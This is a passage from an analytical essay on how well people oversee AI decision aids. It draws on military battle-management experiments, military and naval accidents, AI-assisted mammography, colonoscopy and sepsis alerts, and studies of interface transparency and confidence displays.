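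The task in DASH 2, held in July, was to match weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and as accurately as people. Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. Even at five seconds each, looking through them would take 25 minutes, whereas the War Zone reports that people took about 16 minutes to plan for themselves. In practice, the software would have to pick out a few to show people. How it ranks its solutions then matters more than how many it can produce, because nobody will check those further down the list.

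Robert Claude, a general involved in the programme, told the War Zone that not all of the AI's plans were viable. For example, a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A person with the right training can catch this sort of error quickly, provided the weather is on the screen and the person thinks to look at it. Claude expected that people would have to check plans for the foreseeable future.

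In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account of DASH 3, held in September, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

The comparison favoured the AI in several ways, as John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel in charge, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under stress. Most knew about air operations but also had to plan for electronic warfare and other fields. They had to remember about 20 pages of new material and work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data. The company behind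 the best tool had carefully converted all the material into a form its software could use. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making a plan that a force can carry out.

The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for people in general. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best team of people, or the average tool with people in general. Weather had caused trouble in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not model it fully, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that a tool would now avoid sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

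Even so, AI has improved quickly, and people may not keep their advantage in planning. If an AI tool produces better plans than people do, the value of a human check depends heavily on what happens after the operator rejects a plan. Suppose 97% of the AI's plans are viable, and an operator accepts 95% of the viable ones and rejects 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 plans, the operator would reject 18 that are not viable and about 49 that are.

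| What replaces a rejected plan | Viable plans out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the operator accepts everything | 970 |
| A plan made by people, 48% of which are viable | 953 |
| Another AI plan, 97% of which are viable | 986 |
| Another AI plan, but half of the bad plans come back with a flaw | 978 |

The same operator makes the result worse by starting again by hand but improves it by asking the software for another plan. Replacing a plan by hand also takes 19 minutes instead of one. When alternatives are quick to get and usually good, rejecting a sound plan by mistake does little harm, so the operator can be suspicious. The last row matters because a tool that has failed to account for the clouds once may well do so again. An operator who can say what was wrong with the plan, or correct it directly, would do better still.

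One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described using the tools in roughly this way, saying that some of the AI's plans were about 80% of a solution and gave her a good starting point. This may be the best use of such a tool, but the pilots who accepted a bad detour in the experiment by Layton and colleagues also started from a plan, and it narrowed what they considered.

The published DASH results don't show how well people checked the AI's plans. They omit the share of flawed plans people caught, the share of good plans they discarded, and the quality of the plans they approved. How well people plan unaided is a poor measure of how well they check plans, since someone who needs 19 minutes to devise a plan may need only one minute to see that an AI's plan sends a tanker aircraft too close to enemy missiles. But people who don't know enough to make a plan may not know enough to judge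 one either.

"Viable" is also a narrow standard. A plan can be tactically valid and still target the wrong building, or involve attacking when the commander would rather wait. People may contribute most by deciding whether to carry out a plan at all. They need time to do that well, and a tool that saves 18 minutes of planning could provide it, but the officials who described DASH mostly presented the time saved as a way to act faster and give commanders more options.

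### Accidents

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

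The crew apparently misread correct information from the machine under stress. This resembles disuse, because they did not act on the correct information, but there is no sign that they read it correctly and then distrusted it. Telling them to trust the system more would not necessarily have helped.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Patriot missile battery believed their system's mistaken classification and shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. Because some of their communications equipment was missing, they also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, which might have shown them the mistake. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

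The survey ship HMNZS Manawanui ran onto a reef off Samoa in October 2024 and later sank, although all 75 people aboard survived. New Zealand's court of inquiry found that the crew had not realised the autopilot was still on, and thought the thrusters had failed when the ship did not respond to their commands. The autopilot was working as designed and had recommended nothing, so in Skraaning and Jamieson's terms this was a breakdown in interaction. A test of whether officers accept or reject recommended routes would not have revealed the problem.

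Errors can also enter before any software makes a recommendation. In the 2026 Iran war, where AI assisted with targeting, accounts of the strike on a school in Minab point to outdated data that people had supplied. If those accounts are right, catching the error would have required checking the data against a more recent source, not just checking whether the software had used it correctly. The officers of El Faro could have made a similar check by comparing their weather files with the latest advisory.

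These cases establish that such failures happen to professionals and show how they happen, but they can't show how often, since a crew that catches a mistake in time rarely prompts an inquiry. Even if most accidents happen after a crew has followed its equipment, that doesn't prove that following it is riskier than overruling it. If crews follow it 95% of the time and both choices are equally dangerous, 95% of accidents will still happen after they have followed it.

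A handful of accidents is a poor guide to whether operators should trust a system more or less. After the Vincennes, a navy might train crews to rely on what the system displays, which could make an accident like the Patriot's more likely. An army might respond to the Patriot accident by training crews to doubt the display, and so raise the risk of another Vincennes. To choose between these approaches, the armed forces would need to know how often each kind of error occurs. Combat systems can record what they displayed, as Aegis did in 1988. Investigators could therefore review a random sample of uneventful watches as well as the disasters, and count how often crews contradicted correct information or accepted a mistake that did no harm.

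## Medicine, where laboratory and clinic have been compared

Breast screening programmes already keep records similar to those navies would need. Radiologists record a decision for every woman, and later diagnoses show which cancers they missed. Researchers can therefore ask radiologists to reread, in an experiment, X-rays they judged at work. They can also randomly assign patients to screening with or without AI while real diagnoses depend on the readings.

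A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray, usually of a woman without symptoms. The reader either clears her until the next round or recalls her for further tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears. Both describe decisions about patients, whereas the hit rate and correct rejection rate describe decisions about an aid's advice. A radiologist can have high sensitivity and specificity but a poor hit rate and correct rejection rate.

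### The same X-rays at work and in a study

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less between radiologists. One possible reason is that errors in the study could not harm patients. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists had cancer-detection software in the clinic but not in the study, so the software may account for the difference.

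Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread about 200 mammograms from their own previous five years of work, either at their usual workstation or in a laboratory that copied it. The researchers compared the new decisions with the original ones using Kendall's W, which is 1 when they agree completely. W was 0.72 at the workstation and 0.73 in the laboratory. When another five readers read one set twice under identical conditions, W was 0.77, so the ten readers agreed with their past decisions almost as well as could be expected. Agreement fell to 0.69 when the laboratory left out the women's earlier mammograms.

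These readers tended to do better in the test than at work, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found. The choice of cases may explain part of this. A full set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed the sensitivity at work at 50%. A reader who looks again at cancers they missed will probably catch a few, even with no more skill or effort.

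How common cancer is among the cases in a test also matters. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Half the mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years.

| | Original screening | Study without AI | Study with AI |
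|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

The radiologists in the study found many more of the cancers but also recalled a third of the healthy women. In ordinary screening, where about seven women in 1,000 have cancer, that would mean recalling about 330 healthy women for every 1,000 screened, instead of 20. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the test and became readier to recall. But the radiologists were not the original readers, and they lacked earlier images and patient histories, so how common cancer was may not explain the whole difference.

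The AI's apparent effect therefore depends on the comparison. Radiologists using the AI had lower sensitivity and higher specificity than when they worked alone in the experiment, but higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening. A researcher who saw only the experiment would conclude that the AI makes radiologists more reluctant to recall patients, but they were more reluctant only compared with their unaided reading in the experiment, which was an artificial baseline.

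An experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe supports the explanation based on prevalence. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that Evans's team slipped 100 cancers into routine clinical work slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. Six radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When the same images appeared in a test where half the cases had cancer, the miss rate was 12%.

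By contrast, where people take a test seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared Australian radiologists who read test sets at workshops with others who read them at their own clinics, and found no significant difference in performance. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, but the result suggests that moving an experiment into a hospital does not by itself make it realistic.

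A test may also fail to identify the people who do best at work. Miglioretti and colleagues gave 83 US radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms and compared their scores with their clinical records. Across all the sets, the rank correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for sensitivity was higher, at 0.46, in sets where the cancers were fewer and harder to see.

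Part of the weakness comes from the clinical records. The radiologists whose sensitivity the researchers could estimate had each read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer. If a radiologist truly catches 87% of cancers, an estimate based on 26 cases has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points, so even a perfect test would correlate imperfectly with these estimates. Still, a hospital that chose the people who oversee its AI by their scores on a short test full of obvious cancers would be choosing almost at random.

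### Long reading sessions

Laboratory studies of repetitive inspection predict that people miss more as time passes, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. In England, two people read each mammogram independently. If both work through a batch in the same order, they may be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. In a randomised trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested having the two readers work in opposite orders, so that one would be fresh when the other was tired.

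Having the two readers view mammograms in opposite orders made no difference. Health Imaging reports that 360 readers at 46 centres read nearly 1.2 million mammograms. They found cancer in 0.87% of cases when the orders were opposite and 0.88% when they were the same, and recalled 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively. Each group had more than 5,000 cancers, so a large benefit would very likely have shown up. Detection also did not decline over the day.

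The researchers suggest that experienced readers may be less prone to the effect, or that people who have read for a long time become more reluctant to recall patients without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.9 million routine readings in Norway. Readers made fewer positive readings later in a batch, both correct and mistaken. That fits growing reluctance, but fewer correct positives also mean fewer cancers detected.

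The English trial is a good reason not to assume that a decline found in the laboratory will appear in skilled routine work. It is weaker evidence about people who supervise AI, because the readers in the trial searched every image themselves. A person who waits for software to make a mistake has less to do and may lose concentration sooner.

### Wrong suggestions in an experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on radiologists and wrong AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

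| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct one for about two mammograms in 12. The most experienced did much better, with five or six correct, but were still wrong more often than not.

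These drops don't measure exactly how much harm the AI did. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test how the radiologists would have done without it. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, some of which may have been harder to rate. And a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision.

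The staged error rate also makes the figures hard to apply in a hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. If the radiologists behaved exactly as they did in the experiment but only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the least experienced would give the correct category 78.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% when 30% are wrong. The most experienced would improve from 71.3% to 81.6%. The gap between the groups would shrink from about ten percentage points to three, only because the more experienced radiologists would have fewer errors to catch.

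Rarer errors would probably also make the radiologists less suspicious, so the experiment may understate how readily they accept an error at work. But a staged system can give an easy mammogram a plainly wrong category, which real software may rarely do. The experiment supports the claim that wrong advice sways radiologists at every level of experience, but its percentages could be too high or too low for any particular hospital.

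Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If that is typical, the problem comes partly from how people take advice when they are unsure, and a hospital would not solve it by teaching staff to distrust machines in particular.

In one smaller study, the AI's errors had no measured effect on very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19 in 30. Each group made only 30 of these ratings, so the result doesn't establish that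 experts are immune.

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system missed the cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

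The natural explanation is that when the AI flagged nothing, readers took this as a sign that all was well. Eye-tracking offers some support, since readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the AI than without it (0.44 and 0.47). But they also became less likely to recall the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged (specificity rose from 21% to 39%), whereas following the AI would have made them more likely to do so. Readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round whether or not the AI flagged them, in which case only part of the lost sensitivity came from trusting the AI when it flagged nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers had little experience of using AI, so people who use it regularly at work may behave differently.

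### AI in live screening

The largest body of live evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

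According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate of *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result, was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

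The trial was designed to show that screening with AI did not make interval cancers much more common, and it succeeded. News reports described the result as a 12% cut in interval cancers, but chance could easily explain that difference. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening with AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than screening without it, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI, 93 without). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within the next two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

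Results from routine use in Germany support the same conclusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was no higher with AI. The study was not randomised, so the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the groups.

AI can make radiologists miss more cancers in an experiment yet find more in a national programme, because the programme's average includes the many cancers that the AI marks correctly. Suppose that, among 100 women with cancer, the AI marks 80 of the cancers and misses 20, and that on those 20 the radiologists behave as they did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

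| | Number of cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI marks the cancer | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| The AI misses the cancer | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 80 |

The invented figures in the first row bring the totals close to the sensitivities in the Swedish trial. In this example, patients do better overall, although the radiologists have become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The same totals could come from radiologists who still found 14 of the 20 missed cancers but benefited less from the AI's marks. Totals alone can't distinguish these two cases, so a hospital that wants to know whether its human check works needs the figures in the second row.

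Outcomes can improve even when part of the human check is removed. In a 2026 Spanish study, radiologists did not read mammograms that the AI classified as low risk. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this excluded about two-thirds of the examinations. France's Institut national du cancer (2026) reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and that the recall rate rose by 14.8%. No radiologist could have caught a cancer that the AI had wrongly classified as low risk. The programme found more cancers because the AI was good at finding them and the radiologists could concentrate on the remaining examinations.

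Radiologists also reject AI advice that may be right. In a trial with 54,991 women, radiologists discussed every examination that a radiologist or the AI had flagged and decided whether to recall the woman. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI. Every 1,000 flags from a radiologist therefore led to 142 recalls and about five cancer diagnoses, while every 1,000 from the AI led to 46 recalls and about ten diagnoses.

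This looks like disuse, but the figures don't prove that the radiologists should have recalled more of the women whom the AI flagged. If they picked out the most suspicious 46 in 1,000, cancer would be common among those and could be rare among the other 954. The only way to find out is to follow up the women they did not recall. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* shows one of these women, who had a high AI score and was later diagnosed with invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node.

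The AI can also behave differently in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from England's National Health Service (NHS), where it found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The incoming mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the system flags a case. A radiologist who saw one image at a time would have had little chance of noticing the difference.

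*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, therefore advises programmes to test an AI on their own patients first. It also notes that the randomised evidence for better detection comes from one country and one AI system. A second large trial began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Its leader is Taylor-Phillips, who ran the trial on reading order (University of Warwick, *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer*).

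Such a trial could measure oversight directly, as well as cancer detection. Radiologists could record their decisions on a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's result, or researchers could insert known AI errors into the daily work, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. Ordinary screening already has two readers and a discussion of disagreements, so a planted error need not endanger a patient.

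AI triage will also make some of the laboratory's artificial conditions more realistic, because a radiologist who reads only the cases that an AI flags as risky sees cancer more often. The change may be modest, though. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing the safest half of cases doubles the rate to 0.8%, which is still far below the rate in a test where half the women have it.

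### Colonoscopy and open-ended diagnosis

Colonoscopy provides more comparisons between trials and ordinary work. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software that marks suspect tissue raised the share of examinations with at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14 percentage points. The gain was eight points in the 44 pooled trials described earlier, under six at the rural medical centre and less than two in the German-style private practices. These gains are not strictly comparable because doctors' initial detection rates vary from place to place.

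In the trial of 685 patients, the extra growths were mostly small. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Small adenomas are less likely than large ones to become dangerous, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

During a colonoscopy, the doctor can usually check a false mark from the software by looking at the spot for another few seconds. A growth that the software misses is harder to catch, because no mark prompts the doctor to look again. The doctor has to find it unaided, and that skill may fade. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

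If the software caused that fall, routine use weakens the ability that oversight depends on. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, however. Once the software was available, doctors may also have used it on different patients from those they examined without it, which could change the detection rate without any loss of skill. (The researchers' statistical adjustments reduced this problem but can't rule it out.)

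Checking is harder when the AI offers a whole diagnosis. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of complex cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, far better than the doctors who could consult it. People also often did worse than the AI they were consulting in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

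Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to verify, while verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the studies he reviewed tested this explanation directly, and the doctors may instead have written poor prompts or dismissed answers they disagreed with. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4, which would widen the gap unless doctors also get better at recognising a good answer. Wrong answers are also a risk. In another trial, 44 doctors could consult a language model on six cases, and those given answers with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately.

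### Alerts when time is short

Radiologists can spend an extra minute on a doubtful mammogram, unlike the pathologists who worked against a countdown. Hospital staff often can't take extra time over suspected *sepsis*, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, because delaying treatment can be fatal. Some hospitals use software that watches patients' records and raises an alert when it predicts sepsis or a more general deterioration. Staff can fail by acting on a false alert, by ignoring a true one, or by feeling reassured when there is no alert.

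The Epic Sepsis Model shows how all three can happen with the same software. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before any independent evaluation. Sánchez describes a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and had a specificity of 83%. Of its alerts, 12% were correct. These rates imply roughly the following for 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Alert | No alert |
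|---|---|---|
| Patient develops sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patient does not develop sepsis | 159 | 775 |

If checking an alert takes five minutes, staff will spend 15 hours on the 181 alerts, or about 41 minutes for each true alert. Dismissing every alert would be right 88% of the time and can seem reasonable when other patients are waiting, but it would mean ignoring all 22 true alerts. Telling staff to take every alert seriously would help only those 22 patients, some of whom would already be receiving treatment. The 44 patients the software missed would be no better off, and could be worse off if staff had less time for them or took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

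Experiments on automation bias normally measure how often staff accept wrong alerts. For this software, that measure would miss the two failures most likely to cause deaths. A simulation can test for them by showing nurses misleading predictions, but an evaluation in a working hospital also has to follow the patients who never triggered an alert.

The staff who used the Epic model had not recognised how poorly it performed. Sánchez points out that they saw alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the model's accuracy across a population. A nurse who receives three alerts in a week, all false, can't tell whether the software is bad or the week was unusual. The hospital could find out by comparing a few months of alerts with later diagnoses. Part of the oversight therefore has to happen away from the bedside, where it doesn't compete with treating patients.

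Alerts work better when a specialist can check them quickly and the next step is obvious. In a trial at four US stroke centres, software looked for a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerted the whole team through a messaging system. Among 243 patients who had the clot removed, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner. A specialist could confirm the blockage on the scan before treating it, so a false alert led only to an unnecessary look at an image.

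The trial tested the software and the messaging system together, so the messages alone may have saved some of the time. The trial was also too small to show whether patients recovered better. An average for treated patients gives little information about patients whose blockages the software missed. Those patients might wait longer than before if the team has come to expect an alert.

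## What the interface shows and when

An alert that points a specialist to a scan is easier to check than most. Designers try to make other aids easier to check by showing the aid's reasons or confidence, asking for the operator's own answer first, or replacing the recommendation with a warning or a set of facts. Most of these features take up some of the operator's limited time.

### Reasons and predictions

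Much of the research on transparency uses a three-level model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise it, the first level shows the aid's goals and intentions, the second adds the reasoning behind its advice, and the third adds the predicted result of following it.

For the officer with a storm ahead, a first-level display might show a turn south at 02:00 to avoid the storm with little extra fuel. The second level would add which forecast the software used, how old it was, and how the software weighed wave height against fuel. The third would also show an expected delay of four hours, expected waves of up to five metres, and a 10% chance that the storm also turns south.

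The first level helps the officer understand the proposal. The second helps the officer verify it by comparing the age of the forecast with the latest advisory. The third helps the officer judge whether the likely result is acceptable and notice later if the voyage is not going as predicted. But an error in the forecast would affect all three levels, so the officer still needs outside information to discover it.

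*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems for safety-critical work. In six of them, people responded to proposals, much as they do with a decision aid. Three of these found that transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, and one found no effect. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another. None of the six found a change in workload. The evidence was weakest for people who only monitored a system, since most of those experiments had no performance to measure.

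Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Four used people the reviewers counted as experts, but two of those tested car drivers. Of the other two, one tested airline pilots and one tested licensed nuclear operators.

The nuclear study included three experiments. In the first two, the screens showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment concerned, and extra displays and messages gave further details. Operators responded faster to problems, noticed more of them and reported a lower workload. In the third, software started up the whole plant while separate displays showed its activities. Operators with these displays noticed fewer problems and checked the plant less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays drew operators' attention away from the plant and that they struggled to monitor both at once. A routing aid could cause the same difficulty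 if it explained its advice on a second screen while the officer was watching the traffic.

The airline pilots had to check recommended diversions for other aircraft. They did less to verify the plans when the system was more transparent. This saves time if the plan is good, but the pilots may have treated a clear explanation as a substitute for checking.

The Recommender experiment supports this concern, since its fuller display raised the hit rate by five percentage points and the correct rejection rate by only one. If a display had the same effect with an aid that is right 99% of the time, then out of 10,000 recommendations the operator would accept 495 more of the right ones and reject one more of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy would improve greatly, but the display would barely help an employer who wants the operator to catch dangerous errors.

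Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid but not from a highly reliable one. People may not have examined the reasons closely once they expected the advice to be right. In another experiment they cite, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

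There are signs of a similar problem at sea. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested displays with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred displays that helped them foresee what would happen next, but the displays did not improve every aspect of situation awareness. The researchers also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

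### Why this manoeuvre and not that one

A *contrastive explanation* compares a proposal with a particular alternative. An officer who sees that the software proposes turning right may only need to know why it didn't propose slowing down instead.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* describes a way to generate such explanations for collision avoidance. The software gives each possible path a penalty for each objective, such as avoiding a collision or staying on course, and proposes the path with the lowest total. Suppose a right turn has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the planned course, while the original course has penalties of 9 and 0. The software proposes the turn because its total is 5 rather than 9. To explain this, it finds the objective where the turn has the greatest advantage. Here that is collision risk, with a difference of 7, so the display compares how close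 the ship would come to the other vessel on each path.

The explanation is short because it leaves out everything else, including the objectives on which the alternative is better. In this example, it would not mention that the original course avoids a detour. An officer deciding whether to reject the turn might want to know that, especially if the software has given too much weight to a small risk of collision.

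Four experienced marine officers assessed the explanations using videos of four encounters. They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the software, but were less sure that these contained enough information to make a decision. One ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time in encounters with several ships. The officers' ratings also indicated that explanations add to workload, so the researchers suggest that software could show them only on request.

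In one encounter with two other ships, three of the four officers rejected the software's proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The software did not account for radio conversations, so a comparison of its costs could not have addressed their objection.

The officers could pause and rewind the videos, and the researchers caution that novelty may explain some of the officers' enthusiasm. The study is a good source of design ideas, but it didn't measure performance, so it can't show that contrastive explanations help an officer catch a bad manoeuvre in time.

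### Confidence

A confidence display can help operators decide which recommendations to verify. An officer with time for only ten checks would do better to check the ten least certain recommendations than ten chosen at random, provided the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) provides the best evidence that professionals can use such a display. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence as it changed during the flight.

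Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. This study measured a dangerous outcome, which many studies of displays do not.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that many of the pilots said they did the opposite of any low-confidence advice. When there are two possible responses, this works better than accepting the advice only if the advice is wrong more than half the time. If it is right 30% of the time, always rejecting it gives the right answer 70% of the time. But if it is right 60% of the time, like the Recommender's "somewhat confident" advice, always rejecting it gives the right answer only 40% of the time. In both cases, the pilot is following a rule instead of checking the advice. A display that gives the probability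 as a number would at least show whether always accepting or always rejecting is the better rule.

High confidence can also influence people too much. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for hidden military targets in radar images that appeared for one second. Some students' decisions were made alone and others with an aid that showed its confidence that a target was present. The confidence ratings were accurate, so students were right to report more targets when confidence was higher, but they also made more false reports. When the images were poor and contained no target, students working alone wrongly reported one 57% of the time, compared with 81% when the aid showed 75% confidence and 41% when it showed 25%. Describing the aid as highly advanced also made students more likely to report targets in some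 conditions, although its advice was no better than that of a version the researchers described as obsolete.

Operators can also fail to act on a confidence display. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), participants used a drone that inspected roads for potholes. When simulated bad weather began, an indicator showed that the drone's automatic inspection had become much less reliable. Participants who saw only this indicator kept using the automatic inspection, although they would have done better inspecting the images themselves. Other participants also received a prompt when they seemed to trust the drone too much. They were better at telling potholes from undamaged road, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the prompt was verbal.

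This kind of prompt might help an officer whose routing software is using old storm data. But the software would need a reliable way to detect when the officer's trust is misplaced. If it prompted the officer every time its confidence dipped slightly, the prompts would become more alerts to ignore.

### Asking for an answer first

Delaying advice changes what the operator does before seeing it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, calling them *cognitive forcing functions*. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods, which include showing a recommendation only after the person has given an initial answer and making the person wait before it appears. Both can reduce overreliance, but people find them unpleasant to use and have no help while forming their first judgement.

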